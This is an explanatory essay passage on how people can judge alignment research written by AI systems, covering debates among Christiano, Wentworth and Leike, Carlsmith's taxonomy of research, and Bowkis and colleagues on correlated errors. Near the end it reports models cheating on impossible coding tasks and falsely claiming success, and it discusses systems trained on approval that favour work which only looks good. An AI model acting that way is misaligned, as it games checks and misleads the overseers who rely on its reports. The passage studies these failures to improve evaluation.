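The count may well be right, but the conclusion also requires a claim about how the proposer chooses documents. Suppose a bread recipe contains 20 quantities and times, and a novice would find ten values plausible for each, of which two work. Then 10²⁰ recipes look good to a novice, but only 2²⁰, or about a million, make good bread, which is about one in 95 trillion. Yet most recipes in a decent cookbook work, because bakers don't pick their recipes at random from everything a novice would believe.

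The count also understates how much the evaluator's skill matters, since an evaluator with a lower false acceptance rate passes fewer bad recipes from any source.

Christiano made versions of both points. He argued that the count applies to human authors as much as to AI systems, so it would imply that nearly all human research that looks good is bad, a conclusion he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also thought it obviously wrong that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

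Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process behind a proposal as well as the text. An AI system's thinking may be so unlike ours that it could more easily invent a convincing line of reasoning than follow one. This is a better argument than the count because it concerns where the proposals come from. Another commenter added that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to result from a search for something that merely looks safe.

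How an AI system chooses depends on its training. A system that imitates good researchers would choose much as the baker does. A system trained only to win approval would also not choose at random, since it would tend towards whatever wins approval with the least effort. Christiano thought that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics. Nobody can count the documents, but experiments could test Christiano's claim.

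Leike agreed with Wentworth that people will eventually be unable to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones that look good. But Leike pointed out that precision (accepting few bad proposals) matters much more than recall (accepting most of the good ones). Developers can make up for rejected good proposals by running the system for longer, but producing more proposals doesn't help if half of the accepted ones are bad.

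Leike doubted that unaided people could achieve high precision, though they might manage it when judging the work of the first systems capable of useful alignment research. He was more hopeful about people with AI assistants that point out flaws they would otherwise miss. Those assistants would have to find the flaws that matter, including kinds nobody has described before.

### Three ways to evaluate research

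Some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model cheat less often on a standard test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and formal methods such as proofs | Testing whether critics help people find flaws |
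| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science. Its results take judgment to interpret, but a wrong interpretation usually leads to predictions that someone can test, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way. Philosophers and political thinkers, who must rely mostly on argument, disagree much more persistently. Conceptual alignment research has the same difficulty, so Carlsmith expects it to be the hardest kind to hand over to AI.

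Evaluators can also look at the process that produced a piece of work. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it after learning that respected professors wrote it. For an AI system, the equivalent is evidence about how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first, then using it to study how behaviour carries over and to test methods such as debate. He thinks this might be enough, without major conceptual advances, to build AI researchers as good as the best human ones.

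Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about the step where someone has to combine the results. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each would wrongly reach that conclusion about one dangerous model in five. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about a dangerous model only about once in ten million times. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and for one dangerous model in ten the theory is wrong and misleads every study. All ten would then be wrong at least 10% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the example of a shared theory is theirs.)

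Each of these studies could be correct under its stated assumptions, so a reviewer reading them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up an evaluation, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on each other. They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

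People can correct many such errors by trying things and seeing what goes wrong. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But Wentworth argued in 2022 that people can only fix problems they notice, and that buyers would not start noticing the air conditioner's leak just because a few years had passed. Bowkis and colleagues add that physicists could safely believe in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and better theories changed their minds. Developers who wrongly believe that a very powerful model is safe may not get a chance to correct their mistake.

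### What recent tests cover

AI systems can already do some alignment research where a score is available. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested them on ten measurable failures and compared them with 28 human researchers, each of whom had published a paper on the relevant failure. The results may not carry over to open-ended research. Even on these tasks, the tests for unwanted side effects covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities unnoticed.

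Models also sometimes present bad work as good when no good solution exists. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These failures were easy to detect because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, whereas a reviewer of a research plan usually doesn't know whether a good plan exists.

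Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments closer to that situation. Non-experts with different kinds of AI help could judge work that experts find easy to evaluate. AI systems could take over real research projects whose outcomes became known only after the systems' training data ended. One team could also have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find, which would measure how well people and their assistants find the errors that the first team thought of hiding. Completed research projects may be the better test for unfamiliar kinds of failure, because some of them went wrong in ways nobody had planned.
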